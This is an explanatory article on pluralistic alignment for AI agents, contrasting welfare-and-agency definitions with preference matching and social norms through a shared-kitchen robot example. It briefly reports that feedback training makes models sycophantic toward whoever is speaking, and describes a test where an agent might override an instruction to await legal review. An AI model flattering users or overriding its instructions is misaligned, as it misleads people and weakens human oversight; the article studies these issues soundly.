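# Defining Pluralistic Alignment for AI Agents: Collective Welfare and Other People's Agency

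## Pluralistic alignment, and what changes when an AI system acts

Pluralistic alignment is the part of AI alignment research that tries to make an AI system fit the differing values and goals of many people, rather than those of one person or an average person. Researchers developed its main ideas for language models, which produce text for people to read. For AI systems that pursue goals in the world with little supervision, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a separate definition based on the welfare and agency of everyone affected.

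### Aligned with whom?

People usually describe AI alignment as the challenge of making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, points out that this description does not settle what a system should match or whose values count. The people whose values might count include the company that builds the system, its users, the regulators who oversee it, and people who never use it but live with its effects.

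Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system is directly aligned when it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effects on others. It is socially aligned when its goals fit those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In their example of a failure of direct alignment, a developer who wants an unbiased hiring tool removes race from the training data, but the tool still makes biased decisions because it picks up on names and addresses that correlate with race. In their example of a failure of social alignment, a developer builds a recommendation model to keep people engaged on a social network, finds out that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, and leaves it running. This model is still directly aligned because it does what its operator wants.

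A designer who decides to count more people must still decide how to count them. One common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, collects people's judgements of a model's replies and trains the model to produce replies they favour. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, object that this fits the model to an average preference and treats the differences between people as noise. If half the raters want blunt medical advice and half want it gentle, a reply between the two may disappoint them all.

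*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that testing can then hide the damage. A reply that the majority accepts can fail the same minority every time and still earn a high mean score. Builders of alignment datasets also filter out examples on which raters disagree, which are the ones that would have revealed a conflict of values.

### Three forms of pluralism in language models

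Sorensen and colleagues set out three targets to replace the average. Wu and Bodhwani's survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), illustrates all three with the question of whether the city should expand its car-free streets.

An Overton-pluralistic model shows the whole range of reasonable answers. On the streets question, it would present the case for expanding them broadly, for expanding them with exemptions, and for keeping access as it is. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. They write $W(x)$ for the set of reasonable answers to a query $x$, and a model meets the definition when its output covers that set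 and nothing outside it. Someone still has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and if they decide badly, the model presents weak claims as equal to strong ones. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) also object in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* that a list of opinions leaves out the social positions that produce them. A clinician, a hospital administrator and a patient advocate disagree partly because their roles give them different duties.

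A steerable model adopts a perspective that someone chooses for it. If it were told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it would answer the streets question according to that priority. Formally, the model receives a query $x$ and an attribute $a$, such as a value, a culture or a school of thought, and its reply must be consistent with $a$. Developers must decide which attributes to permit. Broad attributes, such as nationality, may also lead the model to produce stereotypes.

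A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 50% of residents favour broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model's answers over many runs should fall in the same proportions. This is useful to researchers who use models to pilot surveys or simulate a public. But the model also repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them. It also needs a population to copy, and it is hard to say which one a general-purpose chatbot should match.

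There is some evidence that ordinary alignment training works against the distributional aim. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to an international opinion survey with those of people in the United States, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored 0.37 before alignment training and 0.53 after it; Gemma went from 0.36 to 0.52. The distance was larger after alignment training in nearly all their comparisons; the exception was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire. These models are old, but the result fits the complaint about averages.

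The forms can also conflict. A model that lists all three positions every time cannot also give broad expansion alone as its answer half the time. Even a model that represents a population well can fail an individual user. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that training on human feedback makes models agree with whoever is talking to them, so the individual user meets no disagreement.

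Two years on, these aims still organise the field. Wu and Bodhwani, whose survey covers work up to October 2026, keep all three and cross them with the separate question of whose judgements decide whether the model has succeeded. Those judgements may come from a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup such as an age band. The choice matters because success at one level can hide failure at another. If one group chooses option A 80% of the time and another group of equal size chooses it 20% of the time, a model that swaps the two groups' answers still gets the overall figure of 50% exactly right.

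Of the 70 works in the survey, 29 named both an aim and an actual group of people to measure against. Some pursued several combinations, making 38 entries in all, of which 18 were distributional, 16 steerable and 4 Overton. Most of this research concerns answers, partly because Wu and Bodhwani searched for work on language models, so their count doesn't measure how much research on acting systems exists elsewhere. But the measures used also apply to answers, assessing coverage of viewpoints, fidelity to a perspective or agreement with survey percentages. Wu and Bodhwani note that even if a system has an accurate picture of public opinion, its designers must still choose what it should do with that picture.

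### From answers to actions

Sorensen and colleagues expected their definitions to extend to actions, because they saw queries and responses as standing for any inputs and outputs. They suggested that users may want an agent they can steer towards their own needs, and that a distribution over actions could model what drivers on a road are likely to do. Both suggestions are sensible, but neither shows how a system should behave in a place that several people share. The steerable agent serves the person who steers it, and the model of drivers only predicts behaviour and doesn't choose actions.

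Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a shared kitchen in a university dorm, where a robot chef cooks and students later use the same space. The robot is the acting agent, the AI system whose behaviour a designer must decide. The students are the others, the people whom its actions may affect. The milk is limited, and someone may need it later. The robot leaves a mess unless it cleans up. One student has a severe allergy, say to nuts, and a trace of nut on a chopping board could put her in danger.

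A chatbot asked what to do with the last of the milk can lay out the case for using it all, using half or leaving it alone, but the robot can do only one of these. It could be steerable, but the students would steer it in different directions, and if it obeyed whoever spoke last, that person would decide for everyone else. It could instead copy the distribution of the students' preferences. If seven students in ten would happily finish the milk, the robot would finish it on seven nights in ten, and on each of those nights the other three students would get none.

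Spreading choices over time by taking turns is a decent way to settle a menu, but nobody would accept it for the allergy. If the robot washes the board on one night in ten because only one student in ten needs it washed, it may put someone in hospital within the week.

An answer doesn't change the kitchen until a person acts on it, so the reader can compare the views, reject some and then decide. But the students share one kitchen, so when the robot acts, all of them live with the same result, including those who were asleep and had asked it for nothing. They can replace milk, but they can't undo some effects of the robot's actions, such as an allergic reaction.

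Sorensen and colleagues saw less need for pluralism in tasks with a single correct objective, such as efficiency. The kitchen example suggests some caution about which tasks those are, because making pancakes quickly is no longer only an efficiency problem when someone else wants the milk.

Answering and acting are not completely distinct. The recommendation model in Korinek and Balwit's example only put items on a screen, but it still affected people who had no say in it. A system that acts can also talk to the people it affects. The robot could write the options on a whiteboard and wait for the students to vote, but waiting would also be an action that affects them, because it would make dinner late.

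Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) argue in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* that a language model with the power to decide as an agent always expresses a policy, a mapping from situations to outcomes, whether or not anyone planned it, because any way of handling a situation leads to some outcome. They put nine frontier models into three simulated jobs, each built around one decision that a model could not avoid by hedging or presenting both sides. In one job, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will let the chemical spill.

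No model behaved coherently across all three jobs. With the stakes held fixed, rewording a scenario without changing any morally relevant fact shifted how often a model chose an action by as much as 99 percentage points. Libert and colleagues scored only whether the models chose consistently in these dilemmas, not which option they chose, so the finding does not depend on any view about the right thing to do. This sensitivity to wording makes a chatbot's advice uneven, which a careful reader might catch, but it makes an agent act differently toward people when the facts are the same.

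As Ratto and colleagues note, agents also keep track of a situation, use tools, hand out subtasks and work through many steps, so alignment has to cover their behaviour throughout and not just the final output. In the kitchen, for example, what the robot does with the milk at six o'clock limits what anyone can cook at nine.

### A model of decisions over time

Alamdari and colleagues describe such sequences with a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. In this branch of AI, a system learns from experience which behaviour earns the most reward.

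In this model, a state describes the situation at one moment, including how much milk is left, which pans are dirty and which board has touched nuts. In each state the acting agent chooses an action, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to record anything from the past that still matters. After each action the agent receives a reward, which is a number. Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1.

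A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule that picks an action in every state, possibly with an element of chance. The value function gives the total discounted reward that someone can expect when starting from state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, r_{t+k+1} \;\middle|\; s_t = s\right]$$

Here $r_{t+k+1}$ is the reward that arrives after a delay of $k$ steps, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the probability-weighted average over everything that could happen under the policy.

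Suppose the robot earns 10 for serving pancakes and 0 for every other step, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Under one policy, it empties the milk carton into the bowl on the first step and serves on the second. The value of the starting state is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. (If the pancakes burned one time in five and earned nothing when they did, the value would be 7.2.) Under another policy, the robot first fetches water to stretch the batter, which saves half the milk but delays serving by a step. The value is then $0 + 0 + 0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$, so a robot that maximises this reward chooses the first policy and finishes the milk.

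People can have value functions too. A student comes in the next morning wanting tea with milk, which is worth 5 to her. If there is milk in the fridge, she has her tea on the first step, so the kitchen's value to her is 5. If the carton is empty, she first walks to the shop and back, with a reward of −1 each way, and the value is $-1 - 0.9 + 0.81 \times 5 = 2.15$. The robot gained 0.9 by finishing the milk, and the student lost 2.85. Comparing the two amounts assumes that they share a scale, which is far from obvious.

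The robot's reward does not include the student's loss. The model that Alamdari and colleagues use does not represent the students' actions explicitly. It treats the students as part of the environment, and their behaviour appears only in how one state leads to the next. The robot's task ends when the pancakes are on the table. This is a terminal state, which by definition the robot never leaves and in which it collects no further reward, but the student still has to start her morning with the kitchen in whatever state it is in by then.

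## What the definition requires, and how it differs from matching preferences

Alamdari and colleagues want the robot to consider the student's morning while it cooks. Under their definition, a pluralistically well-aligned agent "should attempt to realize its goals" in a way that "contributes directly or indirectly towards maximizing the social welfare of the collective", meaning how well the group fares overall. When other agents' welfare is realized by achieving their goals, the agent "should try to ensure the agency of other agents" in service of the collective's welfare. Agency here is the ability to pursue and reach goals through one's own actions.

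They add that pluralistic alignment does not require an agent to conform to other people's preferences, social norms or conventions. An aligned agent will sometimes satisfy preferences and follow local norms, but they regard both as "useful tools and/or byproducts". They also write that their work "does not resolve that challenge" of defining pluralistic alignment for acting systems. Several phrases in the definition have more than one possible meaning, and which meaning is chosen changes what the robot should do.

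### The clauses one at a time

The robot keeps its goal of making pancakes, but the definition requires it to make them considerately. It doesn't have to give up cooking and spend the evening on whatever would help the students most, which is sensible for a machine that someone bought to do a job. The words "attempt" and "try" also mean that the definition requires effort rather than success. If the robot scrubs the chopping board thoroughly but misses a trace of nut because its camera is faulty, it has still met the definition, even though the trace may put the student with the allergy in hospital.

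This clause covers how an agent pursues its goal, but not the choice of goal. Suppose the university tells the robot to cut the food bill by a third, and every way of doing so leaves students hungry, so none adds to their welfare. The robot could drop the goal, pursue it in the least harmful way or hand the problem back to the university, and the wording doesn't settle which it should do. On the natural reading, a robot that simply carries on is not well aligned.

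The phrase about contributing "towards maximizing" welfare is also ambiguous. Suppose the robot has three options when it serves the pancakes. It can finish the milk, which leaves the students' total welfare at 40. It can save half the milk, which leaves it at 43. Or it can save half the milk and scrub the oven, which brings it to 50. Saving the milk is enough if the robot only has to contribute, but if it has to maximise welfare, it must also scrub the oven and then look for the next useful chore.

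An instruction to maximise is exact but gives the robot no natural place to stop. An instruction to contribute does, but it needs a baseline, which the definition doesn't specify. The robot could be required to leave people better off than if it had finished the milk, than if it had never entered the kitchen, or than they were at six o'clock. Alamdari and colleagues seem to leave this choice to the designer, since they built one reward function that rewards the agent for improving other people's prospects and another that only penalises it for worsening them.

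Contributions may be direct or indirect. Leaving milk in the fridge helps the tea drinker directly. Writing on the whiteboard that the blue board has touched nuts helps indirectly, because nobody benefits until someone reads the note and picks up a different board. Counting indirect effects makes sense, since much of an agent's effect on people depends on what they do next. But with a long enough chain of consequences, an operator could present almost anything as a contribution. For example, an operator could argue that a robot that never cleans contributes by saving the university money, which might one day lower the rent. Someone therefore has to decide how much evidence each link in the chain needs.

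The wording also leaves some doubt about who belongs to the collective. The abstract for the workshop presentation of the definition, *Being Considerate as a Pathway to Pluralist Alignment*, refers to the human agents that the AI "considers to be stakeholders of its environment". Taken literally, this means the kitchen robot has no obligation to the night cleaner if it has never registered her. The definition builds on *Be Considerate*, an earlier method that the same four researchers released as a preprint in 2021 and published at a conference in 2022. The preprint had a much broader scope, which included passive or reactive processes such as climate and waterways.

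The duty to protect agency applies only when someone's welfare comes through achieving her goals. The student with the nut allergy needs a clean cutting board whatever her goals are, so the welfare clause alone covers her safety. Another student is learning to make her grandmother's dumplings. If the robot makes them for her, she gets dumplings but doesn't learn to make them. Her welfare depends on reaching that goal herself, so the robot should leave her the flour, the big pan and an hour at the stove.

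The condition also permits some interference. If a student comes in drunk at three in the morning to deep-fry something, her welfare hardly depends on reaching that goal, so a robot that has locked the fryer has not failed in its duty to her. Someone who believes that running one's own life is good in itself, even when one runs it badly, would object. The condition nearly always holds if agency is part of welfare, as this person believes, but much less often if welfare consists of health and comfort. The scope of the duty therefore depends on a theory of welfare, which the definition does not include.

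The words "in service of" make agency a means to the group's welfare. They obscure the conflict that arises when the group would fare better if someone had less agency.

This wording covers the diversity of human values only implicitly, through welfare. If one student thrives on quiet and another on company, a robot trying to raise the welfare of both has to treat them differently.

### The case against matching preferences

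Preference matching is the view that an AI system is aligned when it follows people's individual or combined preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) calls it the dominant technical paradigm, and *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* observes that even work on pluralistic alignment typically amounts to combining preferences.

Some researchers have extended pluralistic alignment to systems that act. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that pursues several objectives and represents each stakeholder's preferences over them with a separate utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. The agent learns a set of policies that cover the possible trade-offs, and someone selects one when the agent runs. If the stakeholders' preferences change later, they can switch to another policy without retraining the agent.

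Preference matching has real attractions. A designer who adopts it doesn't need a theory of the good life, and people remain free to want what they want. It also has a theorem behind it, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out before arguing against the view. The economist John Harsanyi proved it in 1955. Assume that each person's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, so that a utility function $U_i$ can represent them. Assume the same of the AI system, and assume that everyone shares the same beliefs about how likely things are. Finally, assume that whenever everybody prefers outcome $x$ to outcome $y$, the system does too. Then the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individual ones:

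$$U(x) = \sum_{i} w_i\, U_i(x)$$

The weights $w_i$ do not depend on the outcome. If the assumptions hold, any rational system that respects unanimous wishes is already adding up preferences, and only the weights are left to choose.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the assumptions about people in approaches they call "preferentist", which treat preferences as basic. They argue that people's values and reasons are more basic, and that preferences come from them.

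One of the axioms behind the theorem is completeness, which requires that a person either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to rank the two. If she were indifferent, a small bonus on either side would decide the matter, but here it would not. A utility function can't express her situation because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Incomplete preferences also occur in practice. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) reports a study of two decision-making experiments in which about half the participants chose in ways that the standard models of rational preference do not allow.

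People also construct many of their preferences when asked for them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages: a person evaluates the options by several separate standards, weighs those evaluations against one another as far as she can, and then decides. Suppose the robot asks a student whether it may finish the milk. She considers her breakfast, her wish to be generous and how rude a refusal would sound, and reaches an answer she did not have a minute earlier. On an anonymous form, she would have worried less about sounding rude and might have answered differently. If the robot records only her answer, it can't predict what she would say about the last slice of her birthday cake.

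Preferences also change over time. Some changes come from learning, and a designer can handle those by asking what people would want if they knew more. Others come from adapting to circumstances, as the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued. If a robot finishes the milk every night for months, the students who share the fridge may stop wanting milk. Under preference matching, the robot would then count as perfectly aligned because it had changed what they want. Asking what they would want if they knew more doesn't solve this, because a student who has given up on milk may already know all the relevant facts. A designer could try to combine her past, present and future preferences, but someone would have to decide how much each period of her life should count.

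Finally, preferences can be poor evidence of how well someone's life is going. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that choices reflect addiction, passing fads and social pressure as well as a person's values. If someone puts her career before her relationships, her choices alone don't show whether she is ambitious or has given in to other people's expectations.

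What people's answers measure also depends on the question. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Adding up their answers may track that enjoyment, but it leaves out what the same users think is fair to writers. Raters' judgments of whether a reply is harmful are even further from measuring anyone's welfare. If most raters don't notice a certain kind of insult, the resulting system will keep insulting the people who do.

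*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) goes further and holds that even coherent, legitimate preferences frequently push societies towards dysfunction. The case against preference matching requires only the weaker claim that preferences and welfare sometimes differ, and that a list of preferences doesn't show when they do.

These objections to matching preferences also have limits. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that in narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people are usually willing to trade their values off against each other, so a system can reasonably learn one score from their choices. They would replace preferences with norms that the affected people negotiate, but Alamdari and colleagues do not require conformity to norms either. Someone could therefore accept every objection to preference matching without concluding that welfare and agency should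 be the target.

### Do value functions bring preferences back?

To turn their definition into something a robot can learn, Alamdari and colleagues represent other people by their value functions, the kind of function used to measure the kitchen's worth to the tea drinker. The preprint of *Be Considerate* describes a probability distribution over such functions as "a proxy for evaluating the welfare and continued agency" of others.

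The preprint suggests that the designer could obtain these functions by watching the environment, becoming familiar with it over time, running simulations or crowdsourcing. But economists infer preferences by watching what people choose, and pollsters collect stated preferences by asking a crowd. A critic can therefore fairly reply that the definition rejects preferences as the target but then uses them to measure welfare.

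The mathematical form raises a related worry. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to any method that represents human values as a reward, and a value function is a sum of expected rewards. A value function gives each state a single number, which ranks every pair of states but leaves out the reasons for the ranking.

Using several value functions lets the designer admit uncertainty about a person, but it doesn't solve the problem of incompleteness. Suppose a student can't say whether she'd be better off with a quiet kitchen to study in or a noisy shared dinner. The designer gives her two value functions and thinks they are equally likely to be right. One gives the quiet kitchen 8 and the dinner 3, and the other gives them 2 and 6. The averages are 5 for the quiet kitchen and 4.5 for the dinner, so the robot clears everyone out of the kitchen, even though the student herself hasn't decided which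 is better.

The researchers do not always distinguish welfare from preferences. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024), a companion paper from the same group, discusses schemes for "aggregating people's preferences" across time, with turn-taking and queuing as possible models. Their early experiments cannot show which one they mean, because the researchers wrote the rewards themselves, such as −1 for every step a simulated agent took, and never had to find out what anybody wanted or what was good for them.

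Still, a defender of the definition can reasonably reply that a value function estimated partly from preferences is only a proxy for what people value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept preferences as proxies as long as nobody treats them as the target. If a student keeps choosing a snack that her doctor says is making her ill, a designer who aims at welfare can correct the estimate of her value function, while one who aims only to match her choices has no reason to. Alamdari and colleagues also write of the AI's uncertainty about "what is truly beneficial for different agents", which suggests that they have more in mind than what people say they want.

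The defender can add that a value function describes how things will go for someone from a given state, not what she thinks of the robot's conduct. A student who has never thought about chopping boards has no opinion on how the robot washes them, but a contaminated board can still harm her. This distinguishes the definition from polling people about the robot. It is a weaker reply to a more careful preferentist, who will point out that the student surely prefers not to fall ill.

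The difficulty with this reply is that the defender has to say what counts as an error. Edelman and colleagues describe several attempts to remove errors from preferences. Some economists exclude choices that people make under conditions such as addiction, and other theorists correct for biases. Each attempt needs a standard from outside the preferences, since a ranking of options can't show which conditions distort it. Correcting a value function also requires an outside standard. The defender can't claim that a student's choices misrepresent her welfare without an account of welfare.

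The definition differs from preference matching in its aim, but the same mathematics works for both. If a designer fills the value functions with survey answers, the result is a preference matcher. Using evidence about health, safety and what each student is able to do brings the result closer to what the definition describes. The preprint acknowledges the danger that designers may believe a policy sustains people's wellbeing when it doesn't.

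### Two evenings in the kitchen

Suppose ten students share the kitchen. The one with the nut allergy had a bad reaction in the spring, and since then she has eaten cereal in her room. Each night the robot can rinse the boards and pans, or wash them properly and delay dinner by ten minutes. It asks the students which they prefer. Nine want dinner on time. The tenth says she doesn't mind, because she no longer uses the kitchen.

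If dinner on time is worth 1 to each of the nine, the preferences add up to 9 for rinsing and 0 for washing, so a preference-matching robot rinses. A robot that follows the definition counts the same loss of 9 from washing, but it also considers the tenth student's welfare. She used to cook with friends most evenings. If being able to do so again is worth 15 to her, washing raises the group's welfare by $15 - 9 = 6$, so the robot washes. It still achieves its own goal of serving dinner.

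The robot could instead leave a sealed, nut-free meal at her door, which would leave the others no worse off. But if she misses the cooking and the company, the meal might be worth only 4 to her, and washing is still better. The agency clause describes this situation, where her welfare comes through something she does herself, so the robot helps her most by making that possible.

The result depends on the figure of 15, which may be wrong and which the robot could reach only by setting aside what she told it. She may have come to enjoy her quiet evenings, in which case the other nine wait ten minutes for nothing. She can still stay in her room, though, because a clean kitchen gives her an option without forcing her to use it.

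A preferentist might answer that the robot should have asked what she would want if the kitchen were safe. Both robots would then probably wash the boards. But somebody has to choose the question, and the reason to choose this one is the belief that her first answer had adapted to a bad situation. That belief is the outside standard that Edelman and colleagues have in mind.

On another evening, the two robots act alike, but for different reasons. The student who drinks tea has asked on the whiteboard for some milk to be left for the morning. As before, the robot loses less by saving the milk than she gains. Her wish is settled and well informed, and it concerns her own breakfast. The preference-matching robot leaves the milk because she asked for it. The other robot leaves it because she will be better off if she can make her tea.

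Much of what happens in a kitchen resembles the milk case, so an ordinary trial would not show which kind of robot the university had bought. Testers would need cases in which someone's preferences had adapted to hardship or rested on a mistake, or in which nobody had asked her what she wanted.

### Two rival accounts from 2026

The definition judges an agent mainly by how people fare. Two more recent accounts of AI agents also reject simple preference matching, but they focus on other things.

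Ratto and colleagues treat pluralistic alignment as accountable social coordination. Their example is a scheduling assistant at a clinic. A patient with worsening chronic pain, who has an appointment in six weeks and can't afford more time off work, asks whether to wait or try to be seen sooner. The assistant activates three roles, which represent clinical safety, the patient's finances and quality of life, and the fair use of scarce appointments. Each role makes a recommendation, gives its reasons and must respond to the others.

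The assistant then applies an explicit coordination rule. Clinical risk may take priority when there is evidence of possible harm, the clinic's policies limit which options are acceptable, and the burden on the patient helps decide between them. The assistant might advise the patient to contact the clinic for reassessment through the existing triage route, explain why worsening symptoms justify this, and suggest ways to miss less work. It keeps a record of the whole exchange so that people can inspect and challenge it.

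In the kitchen, a robot of this kind would have one role for food safety and another for the residents who want dinner on time, and it would record which rule decided what it did. This improves on the welfare definition because the student with the allergy could find out why the robot only rinsed the board and demand a different rule. A robot that privately estimates everyone's value function might treat her well for years without giving her a way to do either.

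But documenting a decision doesn't make the rule behind it a good one. The robot could consult every role, apply a rule that puts punctuality first and record all of it, and the patient would still fall ill. The clinic's rule seems right mainly because it protects the patient from harm, which is a judgement about welfare. Someone also has to choose the roles. Ratto and colleagues call this a governance decision and want systems to record why they activated each role, but a person whom no role represents may never learn that there is a record to contest. They have not yet implemented their design, so there are no results to compare with the simulations in *Be Considerate*.

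LaCroix questions whether it makes sense to call a system well aligned without saying for whom. He borrows a framework from economics in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. With AI, he divides the principals into shareholders, who build, deploy, profit from or use a system, and stakeholders, whom it affects. A system can be well aligned with one principal and badly aligned with another, and in each case alignment is a matter of degree. He thinks the idea of completely aligning a sufficiently complex system with everyone is incoherent.

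By this account, the robot that washes the boards is well aligned relative to the student with the allergy and slightly less so relative to the nine who wait for dinner. Alamdari and colleagues would count it as well aligned without qualification, because the group as a whole fares better. Their single verdict helps a designer who has to choose one policy, but it doesn't show who is worse off as a result. LaCroix's account does show this, but it doesn't determine whether the robot should wash the boards.

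LaCroix sorts the sources of misalignment along three axes. The objectives axis concerns how well the system's formal goal captures what its principals really want. The information axis concerns whether they can understand and check what it does. The principals axis concerns whose interests count. He expects problems on all three axes to become harder as systems grow more general, are used in more settings and affect more kinds of people. A single robot in one dormitory is a fairly easy case, but the same software running in ten thousand kitchens would have to deal with allergies, religious rules and household customs that its designers had never considered.

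He also argues that when objectives are complex enough, nobody can measure the degree of misalignment, even in principle. If designers could measure the gap between a system's formal goal and the true one, they could use the measurement to write a better goal, but the gap exists because they couldn't write one. This would be a serious problem for a definition that depends on estimating welfare, but the argument is strongest against a complete and exact measure. The university doesn't need one to see that a student in hospital is worse off than nine students who ate ten minutes late.

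LaCroix concludes that alignment is a governance problem that institutions have to manage continually. Fair procedures help with disputes over whose interests count, but he doubts they are enough, since people can agree on a procedure and still end up with a flawed objective or a system they can't inspect. That doubt applies to the coordination that Ratto and colleagues propose, although their audit records are meant to help with inspection.

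The welfare definition also has a gap on the information axis, because it does not require the agent to let the people it affects check what it has done. A robot could satisfy every clause without giving the student with the allergy any way to find out whether it had washed the board.

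## What social norms contribute

A house rule would let the student with the allergy check the robot's behavior. If everyone had agreed that whoever chops nuts must wash the board in hot water and hang it up wet, she could tell from the board whether the robot had complied, without knowing how much it valued her evenings. Yet Alamdari and colleagues do not require a well-aligned agent to conform to social norms, and whether they are right depends on what norms are for.

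### Target, tool or by-product

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines norms in terms of conventions and sanctions. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people repeat mainly because others have done so before. For example, people in English-speaking countries answer the phone with "hello", but another word would work just as well, and each speaker would have a reason to switch to it if everybody else did. A sanction is anything people say or do that conveys social approval or disapproval. A behaviour is a norm when people across a society, strangers included, conventionally approve of it or disapprove of the alternative.

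Driving on the correct side of the road is both a convention and a norm. Skilful woodworking can be a norm without being a convention, because people praise it but woodworkers do it to make sturdy chairs rather than because others do. Some norms are explicit, such as laws. Others are implicit, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, and people agree on what violates them without being able to state the rule. A sanction can have an effect without reaching the offender, since a newcomer can learn the norm from gossip about somebody else. A custom among ten students sharing a house is narrower than the society-wide patterns in this definition, but it affects anyone who moves in, including a robot, in much the same way.

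Suppose the custom is to wipe the counter after cooking, and the robot wipes it. Following the norm may be its goal, in which case it would wipe the counter even if it were sure that nobody would benefit. It may instead use the norm as a guide to the students' welfare. Or conformity may be a by-product. A robot that has never come across the rule might still wipe the counter because it predicts that a sticky one will spoil the next cook's evening.

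Alamdari and colleagues tentatively treat norms as tools and by-products, but they neither argue for this at length nor test it. Their description of the considerate robot chef includes following norms, such as cleaning up immediately after cooking. This is consistent with their view, because a robot would ordinarily wipe the counter in any of the three cases. The difference between the cases matters when following a norm conflicts with the students' welfare, or when the robot doesn't know why a norm exists.

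### Why a welfare-seeking robot would usually conform

Suppose the students keep their one large frying pan on a hook by the window. The drawer beside the sink is closer, so the robot would save a minute by putting the pan there. But four students will want the pan the next day, and each will look on the hook first. If each then spends two minutes searching for it, they will lose eight minutes in total.

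The hook is the better place for the pan only if enough students look there first. If a share $p$ of them do and the rest try the drawer first, putting the pan in the drawer adds $8p$ minutes of searching. Hanging it up adds $8(1-p)$ minutes of searching and takes the robot an extra minute. The two totals are equal when $p = 9/16$, so a robot that counts everyone's time equally should use the hook if more than about 56% of the students look there first.

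The robot might try to change the convention by putting the pan in the drawer. If the students took three days to learn about the drawer, they would lose 24 minutes between them, and the robot, saving a minute a day, would need 24 days to make that up. But this assumes that the students start using the drawer too. If they keep hanging the pan up, it could be in either place on any day, and everyone will have to guess where to look first. Leibo and colleagues make the general point that one individual can disrupt a convention, but establishing a new one takes enough people changing together.

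A robot could keep hanging the pan on the hook without representing the convention. In the model that Alamdari and colleagues use, other people follow fixed policies, so they go on behaving as they do now. If a student's policy is to look on the hook first, she will do worse when the pan is in the drawer, and her value function will be lower. A robot that gives weight to her value function will therefore hang the pan up. So will a robot that protects only what people are able to do, since a student who can't find the pan can't cook with it.

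This depends on how the designer estimates the value function, which has to reflect what the student knows. If the designer instead calculates how well the student could do by walking straight to the pan wherever it is, the hook and the drawer will look almost equally good, and the robot will use the drawer.

Norms can also give the robot evidence of needs it can't observe. The pan might hang by the window because one student is vegetarian and won't use a pan that has been lying among the greasy ones in the drawer, though she has never told the robot this. Suppose 2% of kitchens have someone with such a need, and 90% of those kitchens keep a pan apart, while 10% of the other kitchens do so for no particular reason. Out of 1,000 kitchens, 18 have both the need and the custom, and 98 have only the custom. A robot that sees the custom should put the chance of a hidden need at 18 in 116, or about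 16%.

If spoiling the pan for her is as bad as losing 20 minutes, the expected loss from using the drawer, leaving aside the searching, was 0.4 minutes before the robot noticed the custom and 3.1 minutes afterwards. The robot would gain only 1 minute by using the drawer. The norm is a tool here because the robot could not have learned of the need from anything else in the kitchen.

Leibo and colleagues give a more serious example, in which a group may avoid poisonous plants because its members believe the plants are sacred and condemn anyone who eats them. The explanation has nothing to do with poison, but the rule keeps people alive. An agent that followed only the rules it could justify for itself would discard this rule.

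Many customs don't reflect a hidden need, though. If half the kitchens without such a student kept a pan apart anyway, the chance of a hidden need would fall below 4% and the expected loss to 0.7, and the robot would be right to use the drawer if nobody had to search. The value of a norm as evidence depends on how often norms arise for no good reason, which is hard to estimate from one kitchen.

### The case for making norms the target

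Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give norms a larger part. They reject preferences as the target of alignment and propose that each AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should act as a good assistant would, without assuming that it knows what its user wants or pretending that a hard choice has an obvious answer. It should put its user's interests first but also respect other people, so it may refuse to help its user hurt someone.

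Leibo and colleagues argue that developers already do something like this. When raters judge whether a model's reply is helpful, harmless or truthful, they apply a criterion rather than report their own preferences. They compare such raters to jurors, who apply the law as the court explains it to them.

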